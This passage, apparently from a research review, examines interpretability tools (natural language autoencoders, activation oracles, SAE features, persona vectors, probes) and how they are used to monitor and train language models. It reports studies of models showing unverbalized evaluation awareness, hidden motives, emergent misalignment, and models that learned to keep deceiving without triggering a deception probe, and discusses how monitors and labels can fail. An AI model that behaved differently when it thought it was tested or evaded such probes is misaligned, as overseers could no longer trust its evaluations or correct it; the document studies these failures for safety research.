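They prevented this with a starting phase, in which another model supplied examples of good descriptions. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 text snippets cut off at random points and asked it what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" where each snippet ends. They then trained the verbalizer to produce Claude's guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses. This phase alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. In the main training, a penalty kept the verbalizer's writing close to what it had learned in the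 starting phase.

The researchers write that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and inevitably introduces unknown biases. They tried to limit these by using mostly ordinary text, with few chats in which Claude might second-guess an assistant's motives. But the verbalizer still learns its vocabulary from Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking, which Claude made without looking inside the model.

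### Oracles that answer questions

A related tool, the activation oracle, answers questions about an activation. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples with known answers. The oracles learned to answer questions about the instructions a model had received and yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. They were also trained to predict the words just before or after the activation.

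The oracles did well on models with hidden knowledge. One test used 20 models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. But Karvonen and colleagues also report that the oracle often guesses wrong, and that it answers even when its confidence is low because it was not trained to express uncertainty.

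The person questioning an oracle supplies the loaded word. The question "Is the model trying to deceive the user?" invites an answer about deception, and the oracle may say yes because that makes a plausible story. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question shifted scores by up to 10%. A verbalizer gets no question, so if it mentions deception, that is better evidence that something in the activation led to it. The mention could still come from the verbalizer's tendency to use the word.

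### How often the sentences are right

To test whether the descriptions carry information, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to answer questions with known answers, such as what a user's occupation is. Accuracy rose during training, though for Claude Opus 4.6 it rose only from 83% to 86% on one set of classification questions. Shuffling the descriptions, paraphrasing them or translating them into French barely harmed reconstruction, which suggests that the two copies pass information through ordinary meaning rather than a private code.

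However, many statements are false. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6, in which 64% of statements about the theme of a text were plausible, but only 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. Statements that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Anthropic's researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes and look for confirmation from other methods.

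This is sensible advice, but "deception" is a theme, so even a verbalizer that reliably gets themes right supports only a claim about the topic. The accuracy figures also cover only statements about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. There is no similar way to check a statement that the model is hiding its plan.

Careful reading helped in one case from Opus 4.6. A user asked for a sum whose answer was 491, and the researchers had rigged the model's calculation tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbalizer's output referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. An attribution graph confirmed that the model had worked out an answer ending in 91 before it used the tool.

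The researchers also tested whether the content reported in the descriptions affects the model's behaviour. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the verbalizer indicated a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the description to be about a mouse, put both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the verses were odd.

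In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions and steering the model with the difference produced more odd answers than steering with a random vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as evidence that the description captures a belief the model holds before it chooses. Šekrst and Geld (2026) suggest a more modest reading in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, that the added vector works like a line in the prompt that deducts points for even numbers. The experiment supports the causal claim on either reading, but it doesn't show whether the description captures a belief or a representation of the instructions. The effect is also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through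 Anthropic's public interface.

NLAs have had their strongest practical results in finding leads. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, the verbalizer's output suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the method, also reports a test on a model trained to have a hidden motive. Automated auditors identified the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one. In both cases, someone could check the leads against a known fact, so false statements wasted time but weren't accepted as conclusions.

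### The same score with false statements

Claude's guesses may shape the verbalizer's vocabulary. Zhang and Turner tested how much of that influence remains after training by changing the guesses in an experiment on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. They used Anthropic's code with a fifth of the usual number of documents.

They first added the same sentence to every guess: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to repeat it, but the main training eliminated it within 100 steps, or about 12% of the run. They then had Claude write a love of Carthage into its guesses, with comparisons to the city's merchant networks. Mentions of Carthage fell to 9% of descriptions after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. At the end, 2 of 1,000 descriptions mentioned Carthage, and neither expressed affection for it.

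These results are encouraging because they show that training can remove an irrelevant opinion, probably because descriptions are limited to 150 tokens and words that don't help recover the activation waste space. The same reasoning suggests that training would remove "sneaky" if a verbalizer applied it to everything, since the word would carry no information. But if the verbalizer used "sneaky" only for deleting files, the word would help the reconstructor recognise deletions, and training wouldn't push the verbalizer to replace it with "tidy".

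In one experiment, Claude had to make false statements related to the text. For example, when the text advertised a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. Zhang and Turner trained one NLA on these false statements and another on Claude's normal guesses. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the statements each NLA made about 1,000 new texts.

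| | Normal guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the starting phase | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after the main training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible statements after the starting phase | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible statements after the main training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false guesses ended with almost the same reconstruction score as the normal NLA, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. "Plausible" here means true of the text, since nobody knows what would be true of the activation. Training made this NLA's statements slightly more truthful and the normal NLA's statements less truthful.

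Zhang and Turner suggest two explanations. Claude usually quoted the last word of the snippet correctly even when told to write only falsehoods, and this may be most of what the reconstructor needs. In support of this, an NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each guess, which describes the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false statements may also carry information because they vary with the text. If Claude tends to invent Portuguese villages for passages about Latin American crafts, a reconstructor can learn to associate "Portuguese villages" with those crafts.

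The second explanation matters more for value-laden words. Suppose one verbalizer writes "persuasion" for a salesman's pitch, and another writes "manipulation" for the same pitch and "fraud" for what most people would call manipulation. As long as each is consistent, a reconstructor can learn either vocabulary and recover the activations equally well. A verbalizer that used one word for both kinds of conduct would score lower, because that loses a distinction, but the score can't establish that "manipulation" is the right word for the pitch.

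The study covers one small, older model. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 makes far more plausible statements, yet its FVE is only 0.61, which is further evidence that plausibility and FVE do not always rise together. The judge may also have been strict, because the false-start NLA's printed example correctly identifies the fragment on which the text ends, and such successes should be rare at a share of 0.7%.

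Other researchers have since found similar problems. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) judged that 92.6% of the statements by the NLA Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B were unsupported or contradicted by the text. The share was lower for the larger open models, but still above 75%. The descriptions were still useful, because a judge that saw only the description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three models, unsupported statements and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved.

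They also show that the usual score can ignore true information. If activations have length 1, the smallest average error a reconstructor can achieve for a given description is

$$2 - 2\,\|\mu\|$$

where μ is the average of all the activations that fit the description. Suppose there are four equally likely activations, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their average is (0, 0), so the error is 2. A description that correctly rules out the last two leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which also average (0, 0), so the error is still 2 and the verbalizer gets no reward for halving the possibilities. Lek and colleagues' alternative training method, which rewards such information, reduced the unsupported share on Gemma 3 12B from 77.8% to 60.8%.

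*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used the reconstructor of a released NLA to judge how well descriptions fit an activation. The true description fitted better than descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It fitted better than a description that differed by one false statement in only 60.2% of 35 comparisons, which is compatible with guessing given the standard error of 6.7 percentage points. A monitor needs to draw distinctions this fine, because descriptions of a model following an instruction in good faith and in bad faith may also differ by only one phrase. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) accordingly judges each statement in a description separately, instead of trusting the whole description because it reconstructs the activation well.

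### Signs of awareness in Mythos Preview

"Evaluation awareness" is the most important of these labels because it affects how far all the other test results can be trusted. If a model doesn't resort to blackmail in Anthropic's simulated office because it has classified the scenario as a test, that result is poor evidence of what it would do in a real office.

Anthropic looked for signs that Mythos Preview was aware of being tested in automated audits, in which another model plays users and invents situations. The researchers removed transcripts that raised the subject of evaluation and applied the verbalizer at the start of each of Mythos Preview's turns. In 83.0% of turns, neither the verbalizer's output nor the model's own text contained any sign of awareness. Another 9.4% were ambiguous, and 7.6% showed awareness, mostly without the model mentioning it. In about 2,700 turns from ordinary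 coding work inside the company, the verbalizer's output indicated awareness in seven (about 0.3%).

The difference between 7.6% and 0.3% is too large to be chance, so the verbalizer is responding to something more common in audits. But the audits are also far more dramatic than routine coding. In one, a user of an illegal marketplace tries to buy weapons-grade uranium, and in another, a credit union's customer hints at suicide. Anthropic acknowledges that false signs of awareness might be more common in real work with higher stakes. Real conversations about suicide would be a better comparison for the second audit than coding sessions.

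The recognition may also come from the verbalizer, which is a copy of a model trained on a great deal of text about AI safety tests. If it receives an activation about an AI assistant and black-market uranium, it could infer that the scenario is probably a test, even if the original model never did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a verbalizer could make inferences beyond what an activation contains.

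A probe has much less capacity to do this, so Anthropic's comparison of the verbalizer with a probe is informative. The researchers built the probe by contrasting prompts that include a statement such as "this is a test" with prompts that describe the same situation without that statement. They found that the probe was noisy and that its results correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's. Two good measures of the same belief should agree more than that, so at least one is unreliable or is largely measuring something else. Both methods indicated awareness in the four examples that Anthropic presents in detail, but the researchers chose those examples for that reason.

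### The 26% on a coding benchmark

In its announcement, Anthropic states that NLAs indicate Claude Opus 4.6 "is aware it is being evaluated" on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark of bugs from real software projects. It gives figures of 16% for a test of destructive coding and under 1% for real conversations on Claude's website.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain in the paper how they counted. They took 50 random tokens from each response and marked the whole transcript as aware if a grading model found awareness in the description of even one. If flagged tokens occurred independently, a rate of only 0.6% per token would be enough to produce the 26%:

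$$1 - (1 - 0.006)^{50} \approx 0.26$$

The researchers call the rule arbitrary and warn that the percentages don't measure how strongly or how often the model believes anything. They recommend using the percentages only for comparisons. The method marked two of 50 internal coding transcripts as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers took this 4% as the approximate noise level. They found rates above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested.

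Their examples also show what the grader counted as awareness. For SWE-bench, it counted "Consistent with swebench task format". For GPQA, a science benchmark, it counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" but not "Indian chemistry exam format". The grader agreed with the researchers' own judgements 97% of the time, so it was applying their standard. But recognising a benchmark's style is different from concluding that someone is running the benchmark now. A GPQA question that a student pasted in for homework would presumably produce the same description.

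The announcement also states that Claude suspects it is being tested "more often than it lets on". This phrase suggests concealment, which would be a claim about Claude's attitude. The 26% figure is not evidence of concealment. A programmer who recognises a bug from a well-known collection and fixes it without comment isn't hiding anything.

### Suppressing the awareness directions

If awareness of tests makes a model behave better, suppressing that awareness should make it behave worse. Anthropic tested this on an early version of Mythos Preview with three contrast vectors. The first came from descriptions of agents that do or don't recognise a test, the second from prompts that do or don't indicate monitoring, and the third from agents that do or don't behave differently when observed. As a control, Anthropic also steered with vectors from pairs of sentences unrelated to alignment, such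 as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station."

Suppressing the awareness vectors moderately increased misbehaviour during audits and reduced how often the model mentioned being tested. The clearest increase was in cooperation with human misuse. Deception increased slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it, and effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. The random vectors had smaller or statistically insignificant effects, as did some of the awareness vectors. Even when steered, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

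The random controls make it unlikely that general disturbance explains the result. The good audit scores depend partly on whatever the vectors represent, but that may not be awareness of being tested. A model has to notice that something is suspicious both to recognise a test and to recognise that a user has bad intentions. The verbalizer's description of the uranium conversation, "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation", combines the two. If suppressing a vector makes the model less suspicious in general, the model would help more users with misuse even if it had never considered whether it was being tested.

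Vectors about trains can't rule this out. A better control would be a vector for suspicion in cases unrelated to AI tests, such as spotting a forged invoice. Researchers could also suppress the test-awareness vector and see whether the model gets worse at recognising phishing emails.

### A belief about being tested, or the look of a test

A model could represent the things that tests have in common, such as invented company names and neat moral dilemmas, without representing that someone is testing it. Similarly, an office worker who hears a fire alarm at 11 o'clock on the first Monday of the month might notice the time without drawing any conclusion from it. If she stays at her desk because alarms at that hour are always drills, she believes it is a drill.

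Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that their method detects unverbalized awareness because it passed three checks. It found more awareness in evaluations than in real use. Steering the model towards or away from the idea of being tested changed the measure as expected on six evaluations. Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged. Šekrst and Geld reply that the method would pass all three checks even if it were detecting a representation of artificial prompts or benchmark formatting. They are right about the first and third checks, where the look of the prompt changes along with the likelihood of a test. The steering vectors used in the second check are more closely tied to testing itself, because they came from a prompt that states that the model is being tested. But adding the idea of a test and then finding it in the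 verbalizer's output shows only that the verbalizer can detect the idea.

If a model behaves well only when a prompt looks artificial, its test results are misleading whether or not it believes it is being tested. The remedy, however, depends on whether it has that belief. More realistic prompts would solve the problem if the model is only reacting to formatting, but a model that reasons about whether it is in a test could use clues that nobody thought to remove. The belief also affects what the behaviour reveals about the model, since behaving well because one believes someone is checking is a kind of pretence.

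Researchers could distinguish a belief about being tested from a response to format by varying a prompt's format and the evidence about its purpose independently. They could leave a benchmark question unchanged but add convincing evidence that it comes from a student whose homework is due. They could also take an ordinary-looking request and add one decisive clue that it is a test, such as a file showing that the supposed customer is a script. If the awareness measure follows the evidence in both cases, and behaviour changes with it, "believes it is being tested" would be a reasonable description. If the measure stays high for the homework question and low for the disguised test, it is tracking format.

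Researchers could test this more directly with the method that turned "rabbit" into "mouse". Where a description reads "a benchmark-style question in a safety evaluation", they could replace only "in a safety evaluation" with "from a real customer", steer the model with the difference, and see whether its behaviour changes. They could then restore the original wording and change only "benchmark-style". Denamganaï's results are a reason for caution, because a reconstructor that barely distinguishes descriptions differing in one statement may not turn such a small edit into a meaningful change.

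## Training and filtering models by labelled features

In the cases so far, researchers mostly used labelled features to describe a model or to decide which transcripts to read. Developers can also use them to change a model. Shi and colleagues removed preference pairs based on the activity of "safe" and "unsafe" features, and others have penalised or rewarded features during training. An inaccurate label, which in monitoring sends a reviewer to the wrong transcript, changes what the model learns when it is used in training, and the developer may not notice because the score is improving.

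### The "toxic persona" feature

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for the cause of this effect inside the model.

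Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had the company's GPT-4o model write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. Fine-tuning the model on incorrect answers in any one subject made it misbehave in others too. For example, after training on bad car advice, it suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Fine-tuning on correct answers did not have this effect.

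The researchers then applied a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, using 44 prompts that might elicit misaligned answers. They steered the model with each of 1,000 features whose activity had risen, and selected the ten that produced the most misalignment while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less. They labelled these ten features only after selecting them, by reading the passages that activate them.

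The feature with the strongest effect, which the researchers called "toxic persona", activates on toxic speech by morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to get around a model's refusals by giving it a character to play. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. The change in its activity also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. This label is better supported than most of the earlier ones because the researchers chose the feature for its effects, and then found that the passages activating it fit those effects.

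The feature also gave an early warning, because its activity had already risen substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was malicious and the model still scored 0% for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared only when 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data was bad. The rise at 5% would have given a developer good reason to check the data, but it would have been much weaker evidence about the model itself, which had not misbehaved in any test answer.

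However, the feature does not account for everything that went wrong. Amplifying it made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make its answers less accurate, while amplifying a feature labelled as sarcasm and satire could reduce accuracy. Some other features on the list have harmless labels, such as "understatement" and "first person narrative". Fine-tuning on subtly wrong advice tended to activate the understatement feature, which someone searching the dictionary for alarming words would have missed. Wang and colleagues also describe their task as a relatively straightforward audit, since they already knew what the misbehaviour was and had prompts that produced it.

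Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open models. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice made between 17% and 35% of the models' answers misaligned. Unlike the OpenAI researchers, they used labels to decide which features to steer. From the features that had changed most, they picked about 30 per model with labels about jailbreaks, manipulation, mockery and similar subjects. One in five of these could induce misalignment when steered. Steering a feature in Gemma 3 27B labelled "Harmful Jailbreak Persona" made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning.

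As a control, which many steering experiments lack, the researchers also steered three of the models with 50 features picked at random from the same pool. At the best steering strength, these produced misaligned answers 0.06% to 0.20% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the features chosen by label. The labels therefore helped the researchers find features with the expected effect, even though most of the chosen features didn't have it. The features that induced misalignment most strongly in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to reverse it across all three subjects, while another Gemma 2 feature, "Megalomaniacal Declarations", reduced it to about 1%.

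### Penalising the features during fine-tuning

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used features like these to prevent emergent misalignment. They chose features in Llama 3.1 8B that could induce misalignment in the original model and also reduce it in a misaligned version. They then fine-tuned the original model with an extra penalty, which has this form for features that rise with misalignment:

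$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}\left(z_i - z_i^{\text{orig}}\right)^2$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss. *z*ᵢ is the activity of feature *i* in the model being trained, "orig" marks its activity in a frozen copy of the original model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A feature adds nothing to the loss if its activity stays at or below the original level, and adds 9λ if its activity rises from 2 to 5.

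The test was demanding because the model was supposed to learn a narrow behaviour, such as giving bad financial advice, without becoming malicious in general. Across six subjects, the penalty reduced general misalignment by an average of 93%. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the intended task fell by about 4%. But when Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued the fine-tuning for much longer, misalignment returned despite the penalty. They found evidence that it now depended on other features or layers. The penalised features were a cause of the misbehaviour, as the steering tests had indicated, but other causes were possible.

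### Persona vectors as data filters

A persona vector is a contrast vector for a character trait. To find one, researchers prompt a model to act with different personalities and compare its activations. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 for traits such as "evil", sycophancy and hallucination (making things up).

Researchers can use a persona vector to examine a dataset before training on it. They run the model over the answers in the dataset and measure how far the activations point along the vector. A useful variant, the projection difference, compares each answer with the one the model would have given itself:

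$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_i^{\text{data}} - a_i^{\text{own}}\right)\cdot \hat{v}$$

Here *a* is the average activation over an answer to prompt *i*, and *v̂* is the persona vector scaled to length 1. If a dataset's answer measures 5 for sycophancy and the model's own answer measures 4.8, training on the dataset's answer would change the model little, even though 5 is a high value. An answer that measures 3 deserves more attention if the model's own answer measures 1.

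*Concept Influence* (2026) provides some evidence that this works. The researchers took datasets that cause emergent misalignment, removed the examples that each filtering method flagged, and fine-tuned two small models on the rest. Filters based on the "evil" and sycophancy vectors did better than influence functions, an established way of estimating how much each training example affects a model's behaviour.

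A dataset with a high reading may still not teach the trait. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures datasets from every stage of training against a sycophancy vector. It calls a high value only suggestive, because the vector is a difference between two averages, which doesn't necessarily show that the model uses that direction to generate text.

Vetter and colleagues tested this more directly with their SAE features. They searched a million web documents for the ones that most activated the misalignment features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on the same content did after a language model had rewritten it as questions and answers. A filter that deletes whatever activates a "villain" feature could therefore remove a lot of harmless fiction without checking the form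 of the data, which also matters.

Filters also miss traits nobody thought to look for. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) built eight persona vectors that perfectly separated held-out examples of their traits, then compared two sets of training texts that taught a model the same seven false facts in different ways. The "instructed-false" set measured higher for sycophancy on every fact, by between 0.24 and 0.56 standard units. For dishonesty, the difference was significant on only four facts, and for "evil" the other set measured higher. Someone who screened the texts for "evil" alone could have picked the wrong set as the more worrying one. The paper notes that its detector can't flag a dataset whose problem lies outside the eight traits, which is the situation that matters most in practice.

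### Adding a trait in order to prevent it

Persona vectors can also limit what a model learns from bad data. In preventative steering, researchers add the "evil" vector to the activations while the model trains on data that would make it evil, and stop adding it after training. This works because training mainly changes a model in the ways needed to fit the data. If fitting the data requires a trait at level 5 and the vector supplies 4, the model's weights need to supply only 1, which is what remains when the researchers remove the vector.

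*Follow up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025) tested the method on a model learning new facts. Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 1,000 facts newer than its original training data. Its accuracy on them rose from about 6% to 93%, but it also began to hallucinate more on other questions. Preventative steering with the hallucination vector brought hallucination back to its earlier level and left accuracy on the new facts at 79%. Subtracting the vector after training had the same effect on hallucination but reduced accuracy to 37%. Preventative steering also preserved general knowledge, as measured by MMLU.

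The drop from 93% to 79% may be evidence about the label as well as the method. Chen and Arditi argue that a new fact and an invented one are much the same to the model, because both are statements it would not previously have made. If so, the "hallucination" vector partly represents a tendency to state unfamiliar things, which a model also needs in order to learn.

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger mismatch. The researchers fine-tuned three models on data that encourage hallucination and applied preventative steering at strengths from 0 to 3. They measured hallucination and how often each model complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test. The table compares the results without steering to those at the highest strength.

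| Model | Harmful requests complied with, unsteered | Harmful requests complied with, steered | Hallucination score, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

Without steering, the fine-tuned models expressed the traits at rates of 89% to 100%, so the vector affected hallucination much less than compliance with harmful requests. Most of the change in compliance occurred at steering strengths where hallucination was still above 96%. On these results alone, "compliance" would be a better name for the vector than "hallucination".

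There is another explanation to consider before renaming it, though. The fine-tuning data seem to have both made the models hallucinate and weakened their refusals, and Tang and colleagues suggest that preventative steering may mostly have counteracted the weakening of refusals. They also steered at a single layer, while Chen and Arditi steered at all layers, which might explain why hallucination fell so little. Each result comes from one training run.

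That side effect was welcome, but a vector used for a reassuring purpose can also make a model less safe. Preventative steering against sycophancy raised Llama's compliance on HarmBench from 8.2% to 11.9%. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it left the HarmBench result unchanged but raised compliance with unsafe requests on another test from 42% to 59%. MMLU scores and coherence barely changed, so a developer who checked only those and the target trait would have missed the increased compliance.

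Developers also have difficulty adjusting several traits at once. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of open models with persona vectors, found that some pairs of traits interfere with each other when researchers combine them. It concluded that traits do not work like sliders that can be set independently.

### Rewarding a model for what a probe reads

In reinforcement learning, rewards are easy to compute when a program can check the answer. Checking whether every statement in a long essay is true takes far more work, so a probe that predicts this from a model's activations would be an attractive substitute.

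Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tried this at Goodfire with Gemma 3 12B. The model answered questions on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to web search, labelled the unsupported factual claims in the answers, and the researchers trained probes to predict these labels from Gemma's activations. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes estimated whether a retraction or correction had resolved the problem, and their estimate was the main part of the reward.

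The researchers report 58% fewer hallucinations, a figure made up of three effects:

- Training made the model itself hallucinate less, which accounts for 10 percentage points.
- Inserting corrections into an answer while the model was still writing it made the rest of the answer more accurate, which accounts for 35 points.
- The corrections and retractions themselves resolved further errors, which accounts for 13 points.

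Someone who used the trained model without the probes would therefore get only the 10% reduction. Even the untrained model reached a reduction of about 31% when the probes monitored it and its corrections went into the text. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps with this method cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed text written by the model in training. Training could therefore change the text but not how the copy represented a given text. The model could still have learned to write corrections that the probes scored highly but that were no better, so Prasad and colleagues had Gemini check the results with web search. The share of errors that the model successfully corrected or retracted rose during training.

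They also checked whether the model had lowered its error count without becoming more accurate, either by making fewer claims or by giving answers that were worse in other ways. It made almost as many claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), and in a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time.

The researchers tested whether the probes still worked on the trained model. When they used the reward probes to choose among 32 possible corrections, the success rate was essentially the same whether they ran the probes on the trained model's activations or the frozen copy's. The probes for detecting hallucinations also still worked. Of the claims they flagged, 85% were hallucinations, although they missed 44% of all hallucinations. The result for the reward probes is more informative, because the researchers never trained the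 model against the detection probes, but it comes from a single training run.

These checks are good evidence that the probes kept their meaning for this amount of training, though Prasad and colleagues accept that further optimisation could change that. They count a claim as a "hallucination" if Gemini couldn't support it by searching the web, and the same system supplied both the training labels and the final evaluation. The researchers audited samples by hand, which was possible because people can look up whether a claim is true, but they couldn't have checked in the same way whether a model was being "manipulative".

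### How a falling score can hide the harm

Suppose a developer trains a sales assistant and wants to make it less manipulative. Its harm to customers depends on how much it pressures them, *p*, and on how many of a product's faults it leaves out, *o*. Leaving out faults is worse, so

$$H = p + 3o$$

Suppose a model has a feature labelled "manipulation", and the developer penalises the feature until its reading falls from 4 to 0.4. The table shows what might have happened. All the numbers are invented.

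| What training changed | Pressure *p* | Omission *o* | Feature's reading | Harm *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Less pressure | 0.4 | 4 | 0.4 | 12.4 |
| Omission in place of pressure | 0.4 | 7.6 | 0.4 | 23.2 |
| Fewer exclamation marks | 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 16 |
| How the model represents pressure | 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 16 |

The feature's reading improves by 90% in each of the last four rows. If the feature measures only pressure, its label is correct but incomplete, and harm falls from 16 to 12.4, so 77.5% of it remains. The result is worse if the developer also rewards sales, and if pressure and omission are equally effective at producing them. *p* + *o* then has to stay at 8 to keep sales up, so omission rises to 7.6 and harm increases by 45%.

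The "toxic persona" feature is a partial measure in this sense, since amplifying it affected illegal advice but not factual accuracy. Misalignment returned during Ustaomeroglu and Qu's prolonged training, which resembles the row in which omission replaces pressure. To detect a partial label, a developer has to measure harm without using the feature. In this example, the developer could compare the assistant's sales talk with a list of the product's known faults.

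In the row about exclamation marks, the label was wrong from the start. The feature fired on excited punctuation, which happened to be common in the manipulative examples, so training removed the punctuation. The developer could have caught this before training by testing the feature on calm messages that put pressure on the customer and excited ones that don't. Several of the lie detectors that von Klinski and colleagues retested would have failed in the same way. They ranked obedient false answers above disobedient true ones, so using them as a reward could have taught a model to obey rather than to be honest.

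A label can also mislead developers about whether to raise or lower a feature's activation. For example, training Mythos Preview to keep its "unsafe and risky code" feature low might weaken the refusals that the feature seems to trigger.

In the last row, the feature originally measured pressure correctly, but training changed how the model represents pressure, so the feature now registers only a tenth of it. A developer can check for this by collecting new examples of high-pressure messages from the trained model and testing whether the feature still fires on them.

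### Does training change what a feature means?

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, ran this kind of check. They had Gemma 3 1B, a small model that had not yet had any alignment training, write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments from online discussions. They then trained it to prefer the least toxic reply to the most toxic one, as judged either by a separate classifier that reads text or by probes on the model's own activations.

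After training the model, they tested held-out probes, which were made beforehand but not used in the training, and new probes, which were trained on the changed model. The scores are AUROC values, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Judge used in training | Toxic replies | Held-out probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
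| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

All three methods lowered the share of toxic replies, which was 23% for the original model. Surprisingly, probes remained more accurate when the training had used probes than when it had used the text classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on a probe's preferences favours keeping the distinction the probe relies on. They also fine-tuned the model on toxic comments, which raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38%. With the probe's output added to the training loss, the share still rose to 35%. The probes used in that training became slightly less accurate, though newly trained ones still worked well. Each method was run only once and the toxicity rates are based on 100 replies, so a difference between 11% and 15% means little.

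Toxicity is also an easy case because it is visible in the text. *The Obfuscation Atlas* examines training against a deception probe in a coding environment where models could cheat. Some models became honest, while others kept deceiving without triggering the probe. A strong enough probe penalty and a limit on how far the model could move from its original behaviour together reliably produced honest models. The activations drifted during reinforcement learning with or without the probe penalty.

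Both studies are evidence that leaving a probe out of training isn't enough to preserve its meaning. Any substantial training may change the activations it reads, so a developer has to retest it whether or not it was used in training. Some directions are more durable, however. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that persona vectors taken from very early in the training of the open model Apertus-8B could still steer the finished assistant.

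### The dispute over training on internals

Many AI safety researchers nevertheless want to keep interpretability out of training. A monitor is supposed to reveal problems that don't show in a model's behaviour, but it can't if training has taught the model to pass the monitor's checks. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes a 2022 warning by Eliezer Yudkowsky: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The writer Zvi Mowshowitz later named the practice "the most forbidden technique". *Goodfire and training on interpretability* applies the objection to Goodfire's work, but leaves open whether the company's approach differs enough to avoid the problem.

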